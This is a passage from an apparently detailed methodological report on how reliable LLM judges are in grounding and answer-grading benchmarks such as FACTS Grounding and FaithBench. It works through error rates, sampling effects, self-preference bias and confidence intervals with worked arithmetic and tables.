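When queried separately about each span, Claude passed 13 of the 62 ungrounded responses instead of 28, but rejected 77 grounded ones instead of 39. The sample had more than five grounded responses for each ungrounded one, so the extra rejections outnumbered the extra ungrounded responses it caught, and macro-F1 fell slightly. If half of the responses had been ungrounded and Claude's error rates had stayed the same, its macro-F1 would have been 78 with the span-level template and 71 with the winning template. The ranking of Gemini's two templates would also have reversed. The choice of winning templates therefore depended partly on the proportion of ungrounded responses in the sample.

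However, the templates with the best balanced accuracy give worse estimates of the total. Claude's judged share would have been almost 16 points below the labels instead of 3, and Gemini's would have been 12 points below instead of 4 above. Godbole and Jia saw the same thing when they set thresholds by balanced accuracy. Choosing by macro-F1 doesn't reliably give good estimates either. GPT-4o's estimate is 9.6 points too low with the template chosen by macro-F1, and would have been 1.7 points too low with the less strict JSON template, whose macro-F1 was 66.8.

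### The leaderboard

The first leaderboard covered nine models. Jacovi and colleagues list each judge's verdicts separately for the public and private prompts, before and after applying the filter for inadequate responses. Before the filter, Gemini gave every model its highest score and GPT-4o its lowest on both sets of prompts, the same order of leniency as in the validation. The gap between the two judges was smallest for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the public prompts, where Gemini passed 88.7% of the responses and GPT-4o 79.5%. It was largest for OpenAI's o1-mini on the private prompts, where Gemini passed 75.1% and GPT-4o 51.3%.

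The equation for the judged share predicts a gap of about this size. With the error rates from the validation, Gemini and GPT-4o would differ by 12 points on a model whose responses were all grounded and by 24 points on one with no grounded responses. The observed gaps range from 9 to 24 points and tend to be wider for weaker models.

The same equation applies to the average of the three judges. If the validated error rates held, a model with no grounded responses would score about 45%, and a model with only grounded responses would score about 89%. Scores would then span less than half of the scale, so the true differences between models would be more than twice the reported ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ranked first before the filter with 85.8%, would be close to the top of the possible range.

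The published confidence intervals don't account for the judges' errors. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average has a margin of 1.7 points, the usual result for a share of 85.8% among 1,719 responses. That margin reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and is calculated as if every verdict were correct. The judges' errors add much more uncertainty about the true share.

The order of the models is more stable than their scores. Three judges and two sets of prompts give six rankings. The two o1 models are last in all six, and both Gemini Flash models are in the top three in all six. Jacovi and colleagues also merged the rankings by a method that compares models in pairs, and the result matched the order of the average scores. However, the top two models, which score 85.8% and 85.6% before the filter, change places after it.

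Stable rankings are good evidence that the order does not depend on which of the three judges one uses, but they would not reveal a mistake that all three share. For example, the chosen templates all require a label for each sentence, so a longer response gives the judge more chances to reject something by mistake. A model that writes longer answers could score lower with every judge even if its answers were just as well grounded.

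### Judges that grade themselves

All three judges were also among the nine models on the leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues found that models generally rated their own responses higher than those of other models, by a mean of 3.23%. The benchmark uses judges from different companies partly to limit this bias.

The figure is hard to interpret alone, because a model that scores its own responses higher might have written better ones. Comparing the judges with each other avoids this problem. Averaged over the public and private prompts, Gemini and GPT-4o both scored Gemini 1.5 Pro about a point and a half above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude scored itself 1.4 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. This difference of about three points between Claude and the other two judges is enough to reorder models with close scores, but it is much smaller than the gaps caused by differences in strictness.

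A judge's strictness affects the ranking less than a preference for its own responses, because each judge applies its strictness to every model, though not always to the same extent. Self-preference helps only one model, or perhaps one company's models. Averaging three judges cuts this advantage to a third for a model that one judge favors, but models from a company with no judge on the panel still get no such advantage.

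### The same prompt on other data

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o on four other sets of human-labelled summaries, using the FACTS Grounding JSON template with slight changes to suit summaries. Balanced accuracy was 81.6 on AggreFact, which has summaries from older models, 82.6 on RAGTruth, 76.3 on TofuEval's meeting summaries, and 65.9 on FaithBench, a deliberately difficult set. The result on FACTS Grounding's own sample, 75.3, is within this range. The same judge with the same instructions could seem fairly good or rather poor, depending on which dataset was reported.

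The elaborate JSON template was also no better overall than a much simpler one. GPT-4o averaged 77.4 over the four datasets with Luo and colleagues' 2023 step-by-step prompt and 76.6 with the JSON template. Jacovi and colleagues had good evidence that JSON was the best of their seven templates for GPT-4o on their sample, but Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage doesn't extend far beyond that sample.

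### Version 2: new judges, lower scores

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* announced a second version of FACTS Grounding as one of four tests of factual accuracy. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, runs the tests and keeps the private prompts. The second version uses the same documents and requests as the first, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly modified template.

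*The FACTS Leaderboard*, the accompanying paper, describes a new validation on 320 responses and gives the ratio of grounded to ungrounded as 79:19, which adds up to only 98. The printed rates are consistent with 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses, or 78.75% grounded. The table shows the two chosen judges, the three judges from version 1, and GPT-5 with the old template.

| Judge and template | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Ungrounded passed (of 68) | Grounded rejected (of 252) | Judged share |
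|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new (chosen) | 65.3 | 75.9 | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) | 76.6% |
| GPT-5, new (chosen) | 65.2 | 71.6 | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) | 64.1% |
| GPT-5, old | 61.8 | 79.1 | 49 (72%) | 18 (7%) | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, old | 59.7 | 75.9 | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) | 84.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old | 56.9 | 80.9 | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) | 95.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old | 53.2 | 67.8 | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) | 77.2% |
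| Always "grounded" | 44.1 | 78.8 | 68 (100%) | 0 | 100% |

The new judges have a higher macro-F1 than all three old judges on the same responses. Their scores of about 65 are lower than the old judges' scores of about 70 in the first validation, but the old judges' scores have since fallen by 10 points for GPT-4o, almost 15 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 17 for Claude. The comparison for Claude may be unfair, because the second paper mentions only one version 1 prompt. If that was the JSON prompt, Claude was not tested with the template that had suited it best. It had scored just 56.0 with JSON in the first validation.

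The drops for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large for sampling chance alone to explain. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the ungrounded responses in the first sample and 85% in the second, and the 95% intervals (44–68% and 75–92%) do not overlap. The mix of labels is not the cause either, because a larger share of ungrounded responses would have raised both judges' macro-F1 slightly if their error rates had stayed the same. A more plausible explanation is that the errors in the second sample were harder to spot. If so, a judge's specificity depends on both the judge and the sample, and anyone who applies the figure to other responses is assuming that they are similarly hard to judge.

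GPT-5's two rows show that a judge's results can depend heavily on the prompt. The paper calls the new template "slightly modified", but the change took GPT-5's judged share from 88.4%, which is 9.7 points above the human labels, to 64.1%, which is 14.7 points below them. The new template had the higher macro-F1, 65.2 to 61.8, even though its share is further from the human labels.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 77.2% of the responses, which is within 1.6 points of the share labeled grounded and closer than either chosen judge came. The total is close because its 49 wrong passes nearly offset its 54 wrong rejections. But it passed 79% of the grounded responses and 72% of the ungrounded ones, a Youden's J of only 0.07, so its verdict is almost no help in telling whether a particular response is grounded.

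### Less accurate than a fixed answer

Both chosen judges are less accurate than the baseline of labelling every response grounded. The baseline is right 78.75% of the time, compared with about 75.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 71.6% for GPT-5. It also has a higher F1 for the grounded class, at 88.1, compared with 84.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80.1 for GPT-5.

This is less damning than it sounds, because accuracy rewards a judge for guessing the common label. Nearly four in five responses are grounded, and flagging a response as ungrounded improves expected accuracy only if the response is more likely than not to be ungrounded. Of the 75 responses Gemini flagged, 33 (44%) were ungrounded, as were 46 of the 115 GPT-5 flagged (40%). Both rates are below half, so each judge would have been more accurate if it had flagged nothing.

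The flags are still useful for choosing which responses to check by hand. A response that either judge flagged was about twice as likely to be ungrounded as one picked at random. About 40% of the responses that GPT-5 flagged were ungrounded, compared with 11% of those it passed and 21% of all responses.

The judges can also distinguish between models. Suppose 60% of one model's responses are grounded and 80% of another's. With the error rates from the validation, the average of the two judges would be about 64% for the first model and 71% for the second. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7, but it is still easy to detect with 1,719 responses from each model. The baseline can't distinguish the models because it would give both 100%.

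With these judges, the score cannot be read as the share of responses that are grounded. GPT-5 would have judged 64% of responses grounded in a sample where people judged 79% grounded, and more than half of individual rejections are wrong.

### Scores below the floor

In the first results for version 2, which *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives after filtering out inadequate responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third with 69.9% and 69.6%. Their high ranks could mean that they favored themselves or simply that they are good models. There is less sign of a general preference for models from the judges' own companies, since OpenAI's o3 and o4 mini came last. Claude models no longer have a judge from their own company on the panel, and Grok models never had one.

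The change of judges seems to have lowered scores considerably. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These appear to be version 1 results, and both are around 14 or 15 points higher than the version 2 scores, although the prompts are the same. A chart of progress should therefore not mix scores from the two versions.

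The lowest leaderboard scores provide a check on the validation. If the two judges made errors at the same rates on the leaderboard as on the 320 labelled responses, even a model with no grounded responses would score about 42%, because Gemini would wrongly pass 51% of them and GPT-5 32%. But o3 scored 36.2% and o4 mini 29.3%. The filter could account for some of the difference, though in version 1 it took away at most 5%. More likely, the judges are stricter with these models' responses than they were with the labelled ones, perhaps because the responses are longer or their errors are more obvious. Either way, the validated error rates cannot be used to correct these two scores, because the result would be a negative share of grounded responses.

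### Judges that go out of service

Developers still used the benchmark in 2026. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a March document on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, includes scores on the whole FACTS suite. Google calculated these scores itself, both for its own model and for competitors' models.

According to TrustList's *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash API calls reroute to newer models*, a summary of Google's release notes, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two version 2 judges, in November 2026. Since December 1, requests for it through the Gemini API have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The notice does not mention FACTS, and Google's separate cloud service has its own retirement dates, so the official leaderboard may be unaffected. But anyone who runs the public prompts through the Gemini API with the old model name now gets verdicts from a judge that was not part of the 2025 validation.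 The new judge may well be better, but it could also be stricter or more lenient, and GPT-5's change of template shows that a shift in strictness alone can move a total by 24 points.

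## Small validation samples in papers from 2026

FACTS Grounding's first validation had only 62 ungrounded responses, but Jacovi and colleagues published enough figures for readers to work out every count. Many papers that rely on a judge report much less about it, often only an agreement score on a hundred or a few hundred examples in an appendix. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that researchers don't typically justify the size of these samples. How they chose the examples matters just as much as the sample size, and so does whether they had already used those examples to improve the judge.

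Two of the five validations below test whether a text is grounded in a source. The other three grade answers against a reference, a correct answer someone wrote or collected beforehand. In those three, "positive" means correct instead of grounded, but the arithmetic is the same.

### A high F1 and a total ten points too low

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law that members of the public had sent to a government portal and the National Fire Agency had answered. For the validation, GPT-4o both wrote the answers and judged them. As the judge, it received the question, the official answer and the model's answer, but no legal text. It had to return 1 if the model's answer was correct and complete enough compared with the official one, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers also rated the answers.

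| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

F1 for correct answers is 2 × 61.2 / (2 × 61.2 + 0.9 + 10.8), or 91%, and the judge agrees with people on 88.3% of the answers. But the judge passed 61.2 + 0.9 = 62.1% of the answers, while people passed 72.0%, because it rejected 12 correct answers for every incorrect one it accepted. If the same number of errors had been split evenly between the two kinds, F1 would still have been 91%, but the judge and people would have passed the same share of answers.

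The judge's sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 97%. At those rates, its strictness lowers the scores of more accurate models by more than those of less accurate ones. A model that answered 25% of the questions correctly would lose only about one point, compared with the ten points lost here.

Some of this strictness arose because the human raters had the relevant legal documents as well as the official answer, while the judge did not have the documents. One question was whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The official answer cited one likely exemption and advised checking with the local fire station. GPT-4o's answer listed eight exemptions from the technical standard. The human raters could look these up and accepted the answer, but the judge rejected it. Chae and colleagues found that wrong rejections mostly occurred when the official answer was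 short and the model gave more detail. The 10.8% therefore partly reflects the judge's lack of the legal text, and a judge that had it might have done better.

Chae and colleagues give percentages but not the number of answers. Assuming ordinary rounding, the smallest sample that fits all four percentages is 325 answers. People would then have marked 91 of them incorrect, and the judge would have accepted three of those. The 95% interval for specificity would be about 91% to 99%, or narrower if the sample was larger.

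### Samples chosen by the judge's verdict

When ungrounded responses are rare, annotators who label a random sample spend most of their time on grounded ones. To avoid this, researchers can run the judge first, then have annotators label equal numbers of the responses it passed and rejected. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can answer questions with claims that cite YouTube videos. Three judges (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) compared 11,943 claims with the transcript, title, description and upload date of the cited video. Because the judges checked claims only against text, a claim supported only by something on the screen would count as ungrounded.

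One annotator then labelled 102 claims, and a second labelled 101. In each sample, Gemini 3 Flash had passed about half of the claims and rejected the rest. The second annotator agreed with all 50 passes and 46 of the 51 rejections, or 95.0% of the decisions overall.

This design fixes the row totals of the two-by-two table, so the sample gives a fair estimate of how often each verdict is right (100% for passes and 90% for rejections). Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns, which combine the two rows, so they depend on the rows' relative sizes. The rows are about equal in the sample, but Gemini rejected only about 4.7% of the claims in the full data (3.8% to 6.0%, depending on the topic). To estimate sensitivity and specificity for the full data, we have to weight each row by how common its verdict is in that data.

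| | Supported, by human label | Unsupported, by human label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini passed, in the sample | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini rejected, in the sample | 5 | 46 |
| Gemini passed, per 10,000 claims | 9,530 | 0 |
| Gemini rejected, per 10,000 claims | 46 | 424 |

Sensitivity is 91% (50/55) in the sample but 99.5% (9,530/9,576) after reweighting. Gemini wrongly rejected five of the sample's supported claims, which is a large share only because the researchers had picked so many rejections.

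Specificity is 100% either way, but the reweighted figure is much less certain than the sample suggests. If one of the 50 claims Gemini passed had been unsupported, specificity in the sample would have been 46/47, or 98%. But that one claim would represent 2% of all passed claims, about 191 in every 10,000 claims overall, and the reweighted specificity would be 424/(424 + 191), or 69%. With no errors among 50 passes, the 95% interval for the share of passed claims that are unsupported runs from 0% to 7%. At 7%, the reweighted specificity would be just under 40%. The sample therefore can't show whether Gemini catches nearly all unsupported claims or fewer than half.

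These samples are even less useful for assessing the other judges. GPT-5.2 rejected two to three times as many claims as Gemini, so Gemini must have passed at least half of the claims GPT-5.2 rejected. GPT-5.2's rejections account for the upper end of the audit's main result, that between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims are unsupported. The second annotator's sample includes only 50 claims that Gemini passed, and the annotator found support for all of them. If GPT-5.2 rejected any of those 50, the annotator disagreed with it, so its 94.1% agreement with this annotator is no evidence that its extra rejections are right. The first annotator also accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to GPT-5.2's stricter standard for what counts as overstated.

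In a follow-up test, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for about 1,000 claims, half of them previously judged supported. The model judged 62.6% of the claims supported. They caution that this rate does not describe the full set of claims, because they had balanced the sample. For the same reason, the raw agreement scores in their human validation do not describe the full set.

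Choosing examples by verdict is still a reasonable way to use a small labelling budget. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats judging as a two-stage sample, in which the judge rates everything and people rate a subset. Because the audit has Gemini's verdict on every claim, anyone can reweight its results.

### Tuning examples and held-out examples

Researchers usually refine a judge's prompt by checking where its verdicts differ from the human labels, rewording the prompt and trying again. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) measured how well a prompt refined this way worked on new examples. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. The facts were true, false or about invented people and places. Each list served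 as the source, in place of a text, and the judge rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the output expressed the listed facts, whether or not they were true.

The researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves and reworded the prompt to bring the ratings of one judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, closer to their labels. They labelled another 108 outputs after finalizing the prompt. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human labels on both sets, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa for rating scales. It counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

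| Judge | Tuning examples (540) | Held-out examples (108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

A prompt's score on the examples used to tune it is usually too high because part of the gain is luck, as with the winning templates' scores in FACTS Grounding. A new wording may fix an error that the judge also makes on other outputs, or it may only suit a few of the tuning examples, perhaps including some that people labelled wrongly.

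The table fits this explanation. DeepSeek was the only judge whose ratings had guided the rewording, and its kappa was the only one that fell sharply. For the other judges, the 540 examples were almost as new as the 108, and their kappas moved by 0.05 at most. Kochelka and colleagues conclude that the prompt was overfitted to DeepSeek's results on the tuning examples. Chance probably also contributed. In a sample of 108, a few ratings of 1 where a person gave 5 can lower weighted kappa considerably. The share of outputs on which DeepSeek exactly matched the human rating fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could easily happen by chance in samples of this size. When the researchers reran DeepSeek on the 540 examples with the same prompt, 11.1% of its ratings changed.

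Neither sample represents the full set of outputs. The researchers oversampled outputs that DeepSeek had scored low with an early prompt, because otherwise most examples would have been nearly perfect. On the full set, DeepSeek and Kimi each gave 70% of the outputs a score of 5. The held-out examples were sampled the same way, so the sampling doesn't explain why DeepSeek did worse on them.

The choice of judge affected the answer to the paper's main question, which was whether models are less faithful to facts that they have reason to disbelieve. DeepSeek's scores were 0.177 points lower for outputs based on false facts than for outputs based on true ones. With Kimi, the main judge, the gap was only 0.049. On the labelled examples, Kimi's ratings were 0.35 points above the human ones when the facts were true and 0.16 above when they were false. That difference of 0.19 is in the same direction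 as the 0.049 gap and almost four times as large, so Kimi's bias could account for the whole gap. A kappa that holds up on new examples does not rule out this kind of bias.

Machine learning researchers routinely keep tuning and test data separate, but Arawjo (2026) observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that systems for building judges rarely do. A reader who sees only one agreement score should check whether the researchers used the same examples to write the prompt.

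### Ninety-nine out of a hundred

*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade models' answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The models answered from memory, and the judge compared each answer with a list of accepted answers rather than a source text. Five doctoral students in computer science labelled 100 answers from a small Llama model, and the judge agreed with their majority label on 99.

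The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives 97% to 101%, and the upper limit is impossible. If the judge had been right on all 100 examples, the formula would have given an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data and found that, with 100 examples, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

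The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids both problems. It excludes an agreement rate only if, at that rate, the chance of 99 or more agreements, or the chance of 99 or fewer, would be less than 2.5%. For 99 agreements out of 100, the interval runs from 94.6% to 99.97%, so the result is compatible with a judge that makes one error in every 20 answers.

The number of wrong answers among the 100 also matters, since only wrong answers can show whether the judge accepts answers it should reject. Hu and colleagues don't give this number. In a separate sample of 200 TriviaQA answers from the same model, the same judge marked 32.5% incorrect, so a reasonable guess is that about 32 of the 100 were wrong. A judge that accepted every answer would then have agreed with the students on about 68, far fewer than the 99 on which this judge agreed with them.

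The judge and the students disagreed on only one answer, which was off-topic and contained the phrase "I don't know". The judge labelled it a refusal, and the students labelled it wrong. Neither label counts the answer as correct, so the judge apparently passed none of the wrong answers. But with only 32 wrong answers, the 95% interval for specificity is still 89% to 100%.

Hu and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini as a judge on two other datasets, with a different prompt for each, but compared it with human labels only on TriviaQA. One of the other datasets is SQuAD, where the models find the answer in a passage supplied with the question and are right more than 90% of the time. A sample of 100 SQuAD answers would therefore include fewer than ten wrong ones. Even if it included ten and the judge caught them all, the judge's true specificity could be as low as about 70%.

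### A correlation of 0.97 and a kappa of 0.79

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks models for lists of facts, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award in certain years. The models answer from memory, and their answers are also graded against a reference, in this case lists from Wikipedia tables. A program pairs the items in the model's list with the most similar items in the reference list. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then labels each pair correct or incorrect, and these labels determine an F1 score for the question. This F1 measures the model's list, not the judge. Precision is the share of the model's items that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference items that the model found.

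To validate the judge, people graded 3,313 items from 571 lists that three models wrote in response to about 200 questions. The judge's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the human ones. On single items, the judge agreed with people 92.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.793. The correlation can be much higher than the kappa because it compares F1 scores, while kappa measures agreement on single items beyond what chance would produce.

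Kappa is lower than raw agreement because most of the items were wrong, so the judge and people would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was 79% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, but they still differed on about 240 items.

Many of those errors have little effect on the score for a whole list. Suppose a model lists five items, the reference also has five, and people mark three of the model's items correct. The list's F1 is 0.6. If the judge accepts one of the wrong items and rejects one of the correct ones, it makes two errors in five verdicts, but the F1 is still 0.6.

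The correlation is also high because the lists differ so much in quality. On the full benchmark, the judge gave 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's lists a score of zero, while other lists were complete or nearly complete. A judge that separates very poor lists from good ones will have a high correlation even if it makes small errors on many of them. If every list had a score between 0.4 and 0.6, errors of the same size would lower the correlation substantially.

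As with FActScore, a high correlation can hide a consistent gap. For all three models, the judge's average was 1.4 to 2.8 points out of 100 below the human average. On questions about places of interest, the gap was 5.3 points, yet the correlation was still 0.92. The correlation is good evidence that the judge can distinguish better lists from worse ones. Using it to mark individual items as false for a reader would require results for single items.

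The 3,313 items also provide less information than 3,313 separate questions would. If the judge applies one reference list wrongly, it may make the same mistake on several items and for all three models. Treating the items as independent gives the 92.8% agreement a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. With about 17 items per question, even a weak correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same question would widen the margin to 1.4 points. A standard correction for such clusters exists, but Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples its intervals also contain the true value less often than they should.

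### How the interval narrows

The uncertainty in specificity depends on the number of ungrounded examples, however many grounded ones the sample also contains. The table below uses the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer to the exact one because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. If the judge correctly rejects a share p of n ungrounded examples, the 95% interval is

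[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The last column shows how many responses people would have to label in a random sample if one in five were ungrounded.

| Ungrounded examples | Interval if the judge rejects 80% | Interval if it rejects all of them | Responses to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 84–100% | 100 |
| 60 | 68–88% | 94–100% | 300 |
| 200 | 74–85% | 98–100% | 1,000 |
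| 500 | 76–83% | 99–100% | 2,500 |

A judge that rejects 80% of 20 ungrounded examples could have a true specificity of 60% or 90%. Halving the width of the uncertainty interval takes roughly four times as many examples. The table is valid only if the ungrounded examples are a random sample of those the judge will evaluate in use.

A minimum sample size helps only if it applies to the ungrounded examples. Arawjo's software for analysing judges' scores reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. If one response in five is ungrounded, 15 labels will include about three ungrounded responses, and a judge that rejects all three could still have a true specificity below 50%.

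## FaithBench and other judge benchmarks: how the choice of examples changes the score

A judge's error rates depend on which examples are in the sample, even when the sample is large enough to estimate those rates precisely. Tamber and colleagues tested GPT-4o with the same step-by-step prompt on two sets of summaries, and its balanced accuracy was 85.1% on RAGTruth and 62.5% on FaithBench. FaithBench is harder largely because its creators picked summaries that automatic judges disagreed about.

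### How FaithBench selects and labels summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds on a leaderboard from the software company Vectara that tracks how often models add unsupported content to summaries of short passages. Some passages are intended to cause errors, such as a text that combines facts about two unrelated people with the same profession. Bao and colleagues took ten models' summaries of each passage and ran five detectors (automatic judges) on them: three trained classifiers, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept 115 passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They argued that detectors already catch obvious errors, so annotators should spend their time on disputed cases. They later dropped passages that were garbled or that required knowledge of European sports terms. The preprint has 660 summaries, and the published version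 (2025) has 750.

Eleven people annotated the summaries. Most were specialists in detecting this kind of error, and half had published on it. At least two of them read each summary, first independently and then again after discussing their disagreements. They marked every suspicious span with one of three labels:

- *Unwanted* content contradicts the passage, or is neither supported by it nor true.
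- *Benign* content is missing from the passage, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it.
- *Questionable* content is a borderline case that some people would call an error and others would not.

A summary with no marked spans is *consistent*. Otherwise it gets the most severe label that any annotator gave it, in the order *benign*, *questionable*, *unwanted*. Annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-adjusted score like kappa that allows more than two annotators), was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones. It fell to 0.58 when *questionable* was a separate class.

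To score detectors, Bao and colleagues counted the questionable and unwanted labels as ungrounded, and the benign and consistent labels as grounded. Unlike the usual definition, this treats benign additions, which are true but unsupported, as grounded. In the preprint, twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 44.9% and 57.7%, with GPT-4o at 56.3%. The published version lists 20 combinations of detector and prompt, with balanced accuracies between 48.7% and 62.3%.

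### Why disputed examples give scores near 50%

Suppose two detectors are each right on 90% of summaries and make their errors independently. They disagree on 18% of the summaries (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Exactly one detector is right in each disagreement, so each would have an accuracy of 50% on a test made up only of those summaries.

With five detectors, the result is similar but less exact. If they split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy over such summaries must be between 40% and 60%, even if all five are excellent elsewhere. The selection also removes most of the summaries that all five misjudged, so FaithBench cannot measure how often detectors share a mistake.

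This arithmetic applies only to the detectors that took part in the selection. MiniCheck and AlignScore, two families of trained classifiers, played no part in it and still scored only 50% to 55%, so the disputed summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general. Borderline labels are probably not the main reason, because for nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the errors were unwanted content that the detector had accepted as consistent.

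Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to challenging summaries. The same goes for the detectors' error rates.

### FaithJudge: showing the judge known errors

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FaithBench, tried to make judges better at grading these summaries. Their method, FaithJudge, adds other models' summaries of the same article to the prompt, with the spans that human annotators marked, the related parts of the article and the labels. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so they had the judge grade one summary with the other nine as examples. The table compares the resulting balanced accuracy with that of two zero-shot prompts, which contain no annotated examples.

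| Judge | Luo and colleagues' prompt | FACTS Grounding JSON prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 68.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.8 | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.3 | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.4 | 52.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

Five of the six judges improved by at least 10 points over their better zero-shot prompt. With more examples in the prompt, the judge caught more ungrounded summaries but wrongly rejected slightly more grounded ones. It remained too lenient overall. Of the summaries labelled consistent or unwanted, o3-mini judged 41.7% to be grounded, while 33.9% were grounded according to the human labels.

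These gains don't show how well the method would work on a source with no annotated responses. The examples could help by showing the judge what annotators count as an error, which would carry over to new sources. Or they could help by pointing out the errors that this article tends to cause. For example, if three annotated summaries mix up the same two people, the judge can check for that mistake in the tenth. Every test supplied annotations from the same source, so the results can't separate these explanations. Testing the judge with annotations from other articles would separate them.

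FaithJudge is mainly used for a leaderboard on which new models summarise the same annotated articles, so the restriction does no harm there. The assumption that new models make errors similar to those of the 2024 models in the examples matters more. The gains were also smaller on less contentious data. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge beat the JSON prompt by 12.4 points on FaithBench when every summary not labelled consistent counted as ungrounded, but by 4.6 points on RAGTruth's summaries and 3.8 on its question answering.

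### Merging the borderline labels

GPT-4o's zero-shot scores of 62.5 and 65.9 are well above the 56.3 in the FaithBench preprint, partly because Tamber and colleagues changed the labels. They left out the questionable and benign summaries, and used the most severe label that a majority of annotators gave rather than the most severe label that any annotator gave. The majority rule alone raised the number of consistent summaries from 175 to 203.

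Tamber and colleagues published FaithJudge's verdicts for each label, so its score can be recalculated under other rules. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge rejected 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries, 38 of the 67 questionable ones, 34 of the 84 benign ones and 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

| Grounded class | Ungrounded class | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
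| consistent | unwanted | 86.7 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| consistent | unwanted, questionable | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| consistent, benign | unwanted, questionable | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| consistent | unwanted, questionable, benign | 86.7 | 72.0 | 79.4 |

Merging questionable with unwanted lowers the score by 1.8 points, because the judge rejected only 57% of the questionable summaries. Counting benign summaries as grounded, as the original benchmark does, lowers it by another four points. The score varies by almost six points across the rows even though the judge's verdicts are the same in each.

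That is close to the gap between 56.3 and 62.5 for GPT-4o, but the match may be a coincidence because the prompts also differed. Bao and colleagues used a plain yes-or-no prompt, while Tamber and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. With a prompt from FACTS Grounding, the gap is larger (52.2 in the published FaithBench and 65.9 in the later paper), and the choice of labels is unlikely to explain all of it.

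The rule also changes the ranking of the models that wrote the summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of ten if only unwanted content counts against a model, but falls to seventh if benign additions also count.

### The same judge on eleven datasets

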